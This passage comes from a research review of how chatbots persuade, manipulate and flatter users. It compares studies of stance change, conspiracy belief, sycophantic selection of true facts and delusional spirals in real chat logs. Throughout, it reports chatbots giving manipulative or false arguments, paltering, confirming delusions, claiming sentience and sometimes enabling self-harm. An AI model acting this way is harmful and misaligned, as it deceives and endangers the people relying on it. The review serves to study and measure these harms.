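Much, but not all, of this information was true. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. People apparently responded to the amount of information, whether or not it was true.

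Asking users whether they learned something isn't enough to distinguish learning from persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' suspicion that their partner had lied.

### Persuasion and manipulation

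Changing someone's mind by giving them reasons is not wrong in itself. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as offering reasons that people can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation slightly differently, as a harmful kind of persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason and may do so by exploiting biases instead of telling lies. On this account, a chatbot could manipulate the tenant without saying anything false, for example by making them feel guilty about future renters.

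Akbulut and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, also separate manipulative conduct from its effect. They call an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning a "process harm" even if it fails, and use "outcome harm" only when the person's beliefs or behaviour change to their detriment.

Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and health supplements. They gave two versions of the model a hidden goal, telling the first to use manipulative tactics and the second not to deceive. On public policy, 30.3 percent of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 percent of the second's, but the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds. The manipulative instructions did make a difference on some measures in the other two areas, such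 as leading more people to switch supplements.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning other groups was associated with more. These are correlations, and the chatbot may have turned to guilt when people weren't changing their minds. Still, the results fit Shen and colleagues' finding that scores for manipulation barely correlate with belief change. Measuring drift also can't replace examining the chatbot's conduct. Drift without obvious tactics doesn't show that the chatbot informed the user well, because it may have left out important facts.

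There are at least four ways to judge whether a change of mind was good, but each requires something that a log doesn't contain.

| Test | What a researcher needs from the log | What the log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The user's view became more accurate | The user's stance on a factual claim, before and after | The correct answer |
| The chatbot's claims were true and fairly selected | Everything the chatbot said on the subject | The relevant facts it left out |
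| The user would endorse the change on reflection | The arguments that preceded the change, to show to the user | The user's considered opinion |
| The change resembles one produced by a trusted process | Many users' stances on the same proposal | The results of that process |

### Whether the user's view became more accurate

Accuracy is the easiest standard to apply when a question has a known answer. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues show why a researcher needs that answer. They were the first three in a series of four, which had 3,996 participants in total and ended with the experiment on social media posts. In the conspiracy experiments, versions of GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point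 scale and the share of the chatbot's relevant factual claims that were false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguments for the theory | False claims | Belief after arguments against it | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

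The first two versions moved people toward a conspiracy theory about as far as they moved others away from one. The two kinds of conversation would look equally persuasive on a drift score, although one usually left people better informed and the other worse informed. But the largest changes were more often toward the truth. With the safeguards removed, 16 percent of people who heard arguments against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for one.

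Accuracy can't settle questions of value. Two people can both be right that a rent cap would shrink the supply of rental housing by 5 percent and still disagree about whether protecting current tenants is worth that loss. A researcher could score only the factual part of a user's view, but a comment like "maybe a cap isn't the way to go" doesn't separate it from the value judgment.

People can also arrive at the truth for bad reasons. The version without safeguards made false claims even when arguing against conspiracy theories, so some participants probably gave up a false belief because of invented evidence. Their views became more accurate, but it would be odd to say the chatbot had taught them well.

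### Whether the claims were true and fairly selected

Another approach is to judge what the chatbot said instead of the user's final stance. The last row of the table suggests that requiring the chatbot's claims to be true helps a great deal. This requirement cut the effect of arguments for conspiracy theories by more than half and made little difference to arguments against them. In about 15 percent of the conversations where the chatbot had to promote a theory, it failed, often because it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

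True claims can also mislead. When the standard version of the chatbot argued for a conspiracy, belief rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues attribute such effects to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. A fact-checker who checked each of the chatbot's claims separately might find little to correct.

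Even perfect reasoning isn't a full defence. A Bayesian reasoner is someone who revises the probability of a claim according to how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose that rent caps don't in fact shrink the supply of rental housing, but that studies disagree. Any one study finds shrinkage with a probability of 0.6 if caps really cause it and 0.4 if they don't. The tenant starts out undecided, at 0.5, and then the chatbot mentions a study that found shrinkage:

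new probability = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

Suppose the chatbot looks at two new studies before each reply and mentions one that found shrinkage if either did. The chance that neither did is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so 64 percent of the studies it mentions will have found shrinkage, although only 40 percent of all studies do. After 25 replies, the tenant will typically have heard about 16 studies that found shrinkage and nine that didn't. Each of the seven extra studies multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, which brings them to about 17 to 1, so the tenant is 94 percent sure of a false claim.

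If the chatbot had picked studies at random, the tenant would typically have heard about 10 that found shrinkage and 15 that didn't, and the same reasoning would have led to 12 percent. Every study was real and the tenant's arithmetic was correct, but the tenant wrongly assumed that the chatbot hadn't chosen which studies to mention. A tenant who knew how it chose would have realised that whenever it mentioned a study without shrinkage, both studies in the pair had found none, and would have ended up at about 5 percent after the same 25 replies.

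*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses the same probabilities to model how chatbot users become convinced of delusions. The chatbot in the model favors no position of its own. In some share of its replies, it picks whatever best supports the opinion the user has just expressed, and otherwise it picks a true fact at random. A user who happens to lean toward a false view receives evidence for it, becomes more convinced, and then receives more evidence for it.

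Researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted the users who became at least 99 percent sure of the false answer. Half of the users reached that level of certainty when the chatbot could invent facts and always flattered them. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate, as did warning users that it might be sycophantic, but neither eliminated the risk. A warned user still has to work out from the conversation how sycophantic the chatbot is, and this is probably harder when the chatbot selects true facts than when it invents them. Even with both safeguards, users were at greater risk than with an impartial chatbot if at least a fifth of the replies were sycophantic.

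*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses a related model in which users expect some flattery and discount for it. They go wrong to the extent that the chatbot flatters them more than they expected.

These results are about imaginary reasoners, but Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found something similar in an experiment with 557 people. Participants had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot showed them another sequence. When it chose sequences without regard to their guess, 29.5 percent found the rule. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, only 5.9 percent did, and that group's confidence rose about as much as with a chatbot told to be agreeable or to confirm their guesses. A five-minute number puzzle is very different from a discussion of rent policy, but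 wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result because people have little personal stake in a rule about even numbers.

A fair selection of facts is hard to require because nobody can say exactly what one is. Any answer about rent caps that is short enough to read leaves out most of what is known about them, and supporters and opponents disagree about which omissions matter. It is easier to check whether the selection depends on who is asking.

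Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, offer a way to do this. They put 220 questions with no correct answer to six models, covering subjects from public policy to etiquette. They first made each model choose a side. Then they asked it for help on behalf of one imaginary user who leaned toward that side and another who leaned against it. Two LLM judges scored the replies from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the model's side. From each pair of scores, they calculated

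own influence = (score with agreeing user + score with disagreeing user) / 2

ask influence = (score with agreeing user − score with disagreeing user) / 2

If a model scores +3 with the agreeing user and +1 with the disagreeing one, its own influence is 2 and its ask influence is 1. Its answers mostly favor its own side but shift somewhat toward the user's. A model that only echoed the user's view would have an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4.

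When users presented a question as a hypothetical, the models gave one-sided criticism of the user's position in 46 percent of replies if the models had chosen the opposite side, and in 16 percent if they had chosen the same side. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85 percent didn't mention that the model had a view of its own.

The claim in the paper's subtitle, that language models "covertly steer advice toward their own opinions", fits the moral questions better than the political ones. On public policy, three of the models mostly followed the user, two usually reached no verdict, and only Grok 4.6 tended to push its own side. A model forced to pick a side may also have only a weak preference. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, took a strong position on only 4 percent of the policy questions. No real users took part, so the study can't show whether the advice changed anyone's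 mind.

The method would still be useful for interpreting a log. A researcher could resend the tenant's first message to the same model, once as written and once asking for a letter against the cap. If the chatbot volunteers objections to the cap in the first case but helps without objecting in the second, it is promoting a position. If it objects to both requests, it is probably being contrary or trying to be balanced.

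### Whether the user would endorse the change

A person who still stands by a change of mind after finding out how a chatbot brought it about has probably learned something. Costello and colleagues came close to testing this. After the pro-conspiracy conversations in the first experiment, they told participants that the chatbot had misled them, then used a second chatbot to rebut the first one's false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, follow-up conversations preserved the effect of arguments against conspiracy theories.

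People seem to have given up the changes in belief that depended on falsehoods and kept the others. But the correction was also a conversation with a persuasive chatbot. Belief ended up lower than it was before either conversation, so the second chatbot must have done more than cancel the first one's effect. Some participants may have agreed with whichever chatbot spoke last.

A user's endorsement of an argument may result from the persuasion it is meant to check, since someone who has accepted an argument will usually think it was a good one. In the first two conspiracy experiments, participants rated the chatbot that promoted a theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. But across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, the ratings favoured the chatbot that argued against the theory, so approval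 does not mislead in a consistent direction.

Another version of the test is whether the user would have changed their mind if they had known what the chatbot was trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. The chatbot had no information about who had received the disclosure, so it couldn't have adjusted its arguments in response.

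The disclosure may have protected people from influence they would have rejected. But the chatbot had instructions to use facts and evidence, so some people may have dismissed sound arguments because they distrusted the source. People can also be persuaded when they know about the attempt. In the eight-week field experiment, the single overt conversation had by far the larger effect, although participants plainly noticed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

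Researchers can't answer either version of the question from a log. They could answer it with the follow-up survey in a calibration study, by showing users the chatbot's arguments alongside what the chatbot left out and asking for their view again.

### Whether the change resembles one from a trusted process

People who disagree about which way opinions should move may still agree on a good way to form them. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts, and answer the survey again. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose using the resulting shifts in opinion as a standard for chatbots.

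Researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes, benefits, voting, energy and, in about half the cases, how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans, each of whom had one conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone.

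For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average shift in the policy conversations with the average shift in the original poll. The two were positively associated for the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01) and for the others (p = 0.02). They found no such association among people who had talked about travel, but that group was a third as large, which weakens the comparison because a significant result was less likely. The six models had very similar effects.

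The conversations didn't reproduce all the effects of the polls. Deliberation had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, but the gap was essentially unchanged after the chatbot conversations. The overall spread of opinion shrank in the polls and grew slightly with the chatbots, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be responsible, since a chatbot may challenge its user less than a stranger from the other party would, but they didn't test this.

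One proposal treats a match with deliberative polls as initial evidence that a chatbot's influence is desirable. It calls this benchmark procedural because people can accept it without agreeing on where opinions should end up. However, the benchmark compares only the results of the polls and the chatbot conversations, not how those results came about. A deliberative poll is trustworthy because participants hear from opponents, read balanced materials and question experts. A chatbot could match the polls closely by telling users "most people who studied this came to support it", without giving them any reason to agree.

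Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots may work through different mechanisms, and they advise against training models to match the polls. They also acknowledge that a chatbot might sometimes do better than a poll, in which case a mismatch would unfairly count against it. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, so the standard depends on their idea of a fair selection.

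The benchmark seems most useful for flagging possible problems. If a chatbot moved people strongly in one direction on a proposal where deliberation had moved them the other way, someone should read the conversations to find out why. A match is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Neither result is evidence about a particular user, because both measures are averages. There are also no deliberative polls for most of the things people discuss with chatbots, and the benchmark's 12 topics don't include housing, for example.

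### The four tests applied to the tenant

The rent transcript doesn't contain enough information to apply any of the tests in full, so some facts have to be invented too. Suppose rent caps do tend to shrink the supply of rental housing, and the landlords who sold their flats were real. The chatbot never mentioned that a cap can exempt new buildings, which would weaken its argument that caps discourage construction. A deliberative poll in a similar city increased support for a 3 percent cap. The next day, a researcher tells the tenant about the exemption, and the tenant says the argument about landlords selling up is still convincing.

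| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Pass on housing supply, no result on the cap | The tenant now knows that caps tend to shrink supply, but whether to have one is partly a question of value |
| True claims, fairly selected | Fail | The claims were true, but the chatbot left out an important exemption |
| Endorsement | Pass | The tenant stands by the change after hearing what was missing |
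| Trusted process | Fail | People who deliberated moved toward a cap, and the tenant moved away from one |

The failure on the last test should count for little here. The poll's participants may have cared more about current tenants than this tenant does, and an average can't show that any one person was wrong to disagree with it. If thousands of users had shifted the same way as the tenant, the mismatch would be harder to dismiss.

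The second and third results conflict more directly, but each helps to interpret the other. The chatbot's answer was faulty because it omitted the exemption, whatever the tenant thinks of the omission. But the omission doesn't seem to have changed the tenant's mind, because the tenant kept the new view after learning about the exemption. If the tenant had asked for the original letter back, the omission would be good evidence that the chatbot had misled them. Supplying the missing facts and asking again is therefore more informative than either test alone, though a persuasive researcher could distort the tenant's answer just as a persuasive chatbot could.

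A researcher with only the transcript and access to the same model could check the chatbot's claims and test whether it raises the same objections with people who oppose the cap. That might be enough to criticise the chatbot's answer, but not to decide whether the tenant had learned something or been misled.

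## What studies of real conversations have found

Studies of real chatbot conversations mostly measure things close to stance drift. Some count conversations in which the user seems to have adopted a false belief, and others count requests for the chatbot to decide something. Qiu and colleagues tracked the range of ideas people mentioned in WildChat conversations. None of these measures compares a user's first position on a claim with their last.

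Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, come closest to tracking drift directly. They used a model to label whether each message in 19 people's chat histories endorsed a delusion, then tested whether endorsements by the chatbot predicted later ones by the user. But the label covers delusions in general, so the labels would stay the same if a user stopped believing in faster-than-light travel and started believing that the chatbot was conscious.

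### False beliefs in 1.5 million Claude conversations

The largest study, by Sharma and colleagues, used Clio on a random sample of Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations in which the user had malicious aims and those with little bearing on the user's beliefs, values or choices, such as purely technical ones. This left about 110,000 conversations, or 7 percent of the sample. Claude Opus 4.5 rated these for three kinds of risk and checked for signs of actual harm where it rated a risk moderate or severe.

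| Kind of risk | What counts as severe | Severe risk, share of all conversations | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgments to the chatbot | 0.01% to 0.076% | None detected |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

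In this sample, 0.076 percent is about 1,140 conversations and 0.048 percent is about 720. Some of the 720 had only a moderate risk, so the ratio of the two numbers, 63 percent, is not the share of severe cases that led to a false belief.

Sharma and colleagues explain the difference between potential and actual harm with the example of a doctor. A doctor who controls a patient's medicines and explains the illness could easily mislead the patient, even if that never happens. Similarly, a chatbot that confirms a conspiracy theory creates a risk even if the user is not convinced. Reality distortion counts as actual only if the user says that a false belief has changed or deepened, or reports acting on it.

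Under the judge's instructions, "that makes sense" and "good point" are not enough, so the tenant's "Ok, fair point" wouldn't count either. This is a sensible guard against mistaking politeness for belief. But the judge relied on users' own statements that they had changed, without comparing their earlier and later positions, and it did not count anyone who came to believe something true. The 0.048 percent is therefore not the share of conversations in which Claude changed someone's mind.

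### How far to trust the 0.048 percent

The accuracy figures mostly concern potential harm. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74 percent of the time. In a separate test, the screening model filtered out about 12 percent of the conversations that the full judge would have rated moderate or severe on at least one of these scales.

For actual harm, the researchers adjusted the judge's instructions until its labels matched theirs on a handful of examples. They argue that a judge prone to false alarms would have flagged many conversations in the larger dataset. That isn't very reassuring when the outcome is this rare. Their analysis of reality distortion drew on 7,200 conversations with a moderate or severe risk. If the judge checked about that many for adopted beliefs, the 720 cases it found amount to one in ten. Wrongly flagging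 5 percent of the conversations without an adopted belief would account for nearly half of those cases.

Sharma and colleagues call their estimates a likely lower bound. People may act on bad advice and never return to say so, or may never realise that a belief is false. They may also express regret in a later conversation, which the researchers couldn't link to the first because privacy limits restricted them to single transcripts. Missing such cases lowers the estimates, while false alarms raise them. Missed cases probably outnumber false alarms, since people rarely announce that a chatbot has changed their mind, but the validation is too limited to confirm this.

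Value judgments are the category most relevant to political opinions, but the study's result for them is its least informative and shows almost nothing. To be counted, a user must adopt a value from the chatbot and later regret it because of the chatbot's influence, all in one conversation. A user who is happy with a new view counts as having learned something. If Claude had talked the tenant out of caring about current renters, the case would have counted only if the tenant had come back to the same chat and complained about it. The researchers also found no examples they could use to test this part of the judge.

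### Escalation, approval and the rise over time

In most of the conversations with a moderate or severe risk of reality distortion, the problem grew as the conversation went on. Users typically brought a suspicion, asked the chatbot to confirm it, and built on the confirmation; the chatbot rarely invented claims outright. One group went from vague suspicions to elaborate accounts of stalking by relatives, colleagues and intelligence agencies, while the chatbot replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

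This is a kind of drift, but it is mostly reinforcement, since the users moved further in the direction they already leaned, much like the simulated users whom Chandra and colleagues paired with a flattering chatbot. The evidence for escalation is also indirect. Claude judged it from 132 cluster descriptions, without scoring the messages in order, and the researchers had noticed that such descriptions didn't always match the conversations. For value judgments and actions, the usual pattern was stable, with users returning for more verdicts or scripts.

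Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs up more often than average. The ratings come only from users who chose to leave one, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Still, training a chatbot on such ratings might reward the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which predicts which replies people will like and helps to train chatbots. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful replies, choosing the replies the model scored highest barely changed the share that were harmful.

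Moderate and severe risks also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The increase continued over several months, so Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May can't fully explain it. A shift toward personal subjects can't fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects.

The trend comes from more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. Suppose that 1,000 rated conversations in one month include 20 risky ones and 400 that users rated to complain about mistakes. If a better model eliminates the mistakes, those 400 ratings disappear, and the risky share rises from 2 percent to 3.3 percent with no increase in risky conversations. Users may also have grown more willing to discuss personal problems. Sharma and colleagues couldn't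 determine which explanation was right.

### Conversations chosen because they went wrong

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat histories of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to the users or their relatives. Many came through a support group, the Human Line Project, and some had appeared in news stories. The histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. One person wrote or received 31 percent of the messages.

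The team read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for individual messages. Some codes cover things the user does, such as expressing romantic interest or endorsing a delusion, and others cover things the chatbot does, such as claiming to have feelings or dismissing evidence against the user's theory. Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to every message, with the three previous messages as context.

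The model agreed with the majority of three human raters on 77.9 percent of 560 test items, with a kappa of 0.566. The raters agreed with each other only slightly more, with a kappa of 0.613. But half of the test items were messages that the model had already flagged. Among the randomly chosen items, only 19 of the model's 49 flags were correct. Rates for the less common behaviours could therefore be far too high. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to find messages for people to check.

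With that caution, the model coded 15.5 percent of users' messages as delusional, and 37.5 percent of the chatbots' messages as attributing great significance to the user or the conversation. The researchers also looked at what tended to follow what:

- In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.
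- After a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.
- After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages.
- After users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4 percent of the time, and encouraged or enabled it 9.9 percent of the time.

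The first two results suggest that the chatbot was following the user's lead. The third could mean that romance keeps people talking, or that people who talk for hours are more likely to turn to romance.

The researchers found the clearest cases of drift by reading conversations themselves. One person began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. Another showed the chatbot articles and friends' comments that contradicted the idea of a conscious AI. The chatbot dismissed both and persuaded the user that they had discovered something dangerous.

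These cases show that such changes happen and what they can look like, but they can't be used to estimate how often, since people joined the study because of the harm and the team left out histories with no sign of delusions. The sample also has no comparison group. If chatbots tell everyone that their ideas are momentous in 37.5 percent of messages, this habit doesn't distinguish people who become delusional from people who dismiss the praise. To find out whether they do, the researchers would need to apply the same codes to equally long histories from people who came to no harm.

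### Whether the chatbot's endorsements come first

Mehta and colleagues used histories from the same number of people, collected through the same support group and media contacts, to ask who influences whom. Their model predicts whether the next user message will endorse a delusion:

log-odds of endorsement = baseline + influence of the chatbot's past endorsements + influence of the user's own past endorsements

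Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each endorsement adds to the relevant influence, which fades by a fixed proportion with every turn. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages, so there are four influences in all. In the table, a turn is a message from the speaker being influenced, and the averages cover all of that speaker's messages.

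| Influence | Strength of one endorsement (log-odds) | Turns until half has faded | Average influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. For a typical participant, the chance of an endorsement is about 5 percent when neither side has sent recent delusional messages, and the chatbot's average influence would raise it to about 7 percent. The largest average influence was the chatbot's on itself. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, which kept the subject in the conversation even when the user's messages didn't.

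The model fitted the data significantly worse without the chatbot's influence on users. But with 390,000 messages, even a slight dependence would be statistically significant, and several things other than influence could produce one. If a conversation turns to telepathy, both sides will probably endorse delusions for a while, and the chatbot's endorsements will predict the user's even if the user ignores every reply. Imperfect labels could also produce a dependence, because when the chatbot agrees with a delusional message that the judge missed, its reply is evidence of what the user already believed.

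The judge could also have created some of the effect. It was given the chatbot's replies when it labelled the user's messages, so it may have labelled ambiguous answers as supporting what the chatbot had endorsed.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown dependence over time but not causation, and that their labels describe messages rather than beliefs. They reasonably consider an experiment that induces delusions unethical. Researchers could still vary how a chatbot responds to harmless mistakes and test whether the same pattern appears.

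### Replaying the transcripts with newer models

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, tested other chatbots on transcripts from 18 of the participants. They selected 589 conversation excerpts, averaging about 19 messages each. After each user message, they had a model write the next reply, and a judge coded it for delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience. The original chatbots had shown these behaviours at a rate of 86.2 percent, compared with 15.6 percent for GPT-5.4.

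Much of that difference is regression to the mean. The researchers picked these passages because the chatbot had behaved badly in them, so almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but its rate was only 50.3 percent when it answered the same messages again. The drop from 50.3 to 15.6 percent is a fairer measure of the newer model's improvement.

Longer histories made some behaviours worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 41.1 percent of the time after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0 percent. Tests with short conversations may therefore make chatbots look safer than they are for the people who use them most. But the test can't show whether a better reply would have changed what the user wrote next, because the user's messages are fixed.

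### Asking a chatbot to decide

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, distinguish between asking a chatbot to answer a personal question, which they call using it as an oracle, and asking it for help in working out an answer. Their typology has four pairs of roles, shown here with invented examples.

| What the user wants | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| To understand someone | Interpreter: "Why is my landlord ignoring me?" | Contextualizer: "What are some reasons a landlord might not reply?" |
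| A judgment | Evaluator: "Is it selfish of me to want a rent cap?" | Deliberator: "How do people see the fairness of rent caps?" |
| A choice | Decision-maker: "Should I move out?" | Strategist: "What are my options if the rent goes up?" |
| The right words | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling my flatmate I'm leaving" | Editor: "Make this text to my flatmate kinder" |

Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted messages into these eight roles or "not applicable". It agreed with one human annotator 72 percent of the time and with another 74 percent. The team applied it to about 68,000 prompts from two public collections, most of them from WildChat, and to 140,834 messages from 52 people who donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories.

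The share of oracle requests didn't change significantly in the WildChat conversations studied, which run from April 2023 to May 2024. It rose among the donors, whose messages run from December 2022 to August 2026. Within each person, the odds that a personal question was an oracle request grew by 40 percent a year. For example, someone who made oracle requests in half of their personal questions one year would be expected to do so in 58 percent the next.

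Whether the share of oracle requests increased depends on what it is measured against. Oracle requests stayed flat as a share of everything the donors typed, partly because the donors asked for less ghost-writing. Excluding the two writing roles, oracle requests rose as a share of all messages as well. The donors' total use doubled each year, so they were certainly asking chatbots for more verdicts than before.

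The donors didn't realise how often they did this. Before seeing their results, they ranked the roles they used AI for, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common one. When an oracle role was among a donor's top three in the data, the donor ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for other roles. Some may have understood the role descriptions differently from the judge, but nearly all accepted their report as accurate, and two-thirds expressed surprise. These results support using logs to study habits that people misremember. They don't show that the donors were unaware of being influenced, because the study compared what they asked with what they thought they asked.

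The researchers received only labels, dates and totals from the donation tool, not the text of the conversations. The tool read the uploaded files in the donor's browser, then sent the conversations to Google's Gemini service for labelling, with the donor's consent.

### Why asking isn't adopting

Cheng and colleagues note that usage data often doesn't reveal whether people followed a chatbot's advice. A person who asks "Should I move out?" may follow the answer, ignore it, or ask three friends as well. They may also have already decided and want someone to agree. Cheng and colleagues mention research on coin tosses, in which people's reactions to the result revealed what they already wanted. Similarly, someone disappointed by a chatbot's "yes" might realize they want to stay, and decide to do so. The question would look the same in the log in all of these cases.

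Conversely, the invented tenant asked only for a letter, so a count of oracle requests would miss the argument that the chatbot volunteered.

Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people used a flattering, a challenging or a balanced chatbot. Oracle requests made up 5.4 percent of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5 percent to the challenging one and 4.4 percent to the balanced one. A chatbot's manner can therefore change how people use it, and both flattery and challenge led to more oracle requests than balance did. The differences didn't grow over the three weeks, which gives little support to the idea that people become steadily more dependent.

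### Which links each study tests

The table compares the three main studies on each inference needed to judge influence from a log. The middle column includes the follow-up by Mehta and colleagues.

| Link | Claude conversations | Delusional spirals | Oracle requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records that represent users | Strong for one week of one company's consumer users | Weak, chosen for harm | Mixed public data and 52 donors |
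| Privacy | Researchers saw summaries and totals | Researchers read histories with identifying details removed | Researchers received only labels from donors |
| Accurate coding | Tested for risk, barely tested for adopted beliefs | Moderate agreement with people | Fairly good agreement with people |
| Movement in stance | Users' own statements that they changed | Order of endorsements, but not on one fixed claim | Not tested |
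| Change in belief | Some statements of conviction and reported actions | No measure before and after | Not tested |
| Caused by the chatbot | Not tested | Consistent with influence, not proof of it | Tested for asking, not for changing one's mind |
| Good or bad for the user | Requires a false belief or regret | Users or relatives reported harm | Some donors wanted to ask for fewer verdicts |

Strong results from different studies can't be reliably combined, for instance by taking the rate of false beliefs from the Claude study and the chatbot's influence from the delusion study. The two studies cover different people, mostly using different chatbots, and define their outcomes differently. Nobody knows whether someone who thanks Claude for opening their eyes to a conspiracy resembles someone who spent months building a theory of physics with GPT-4o.
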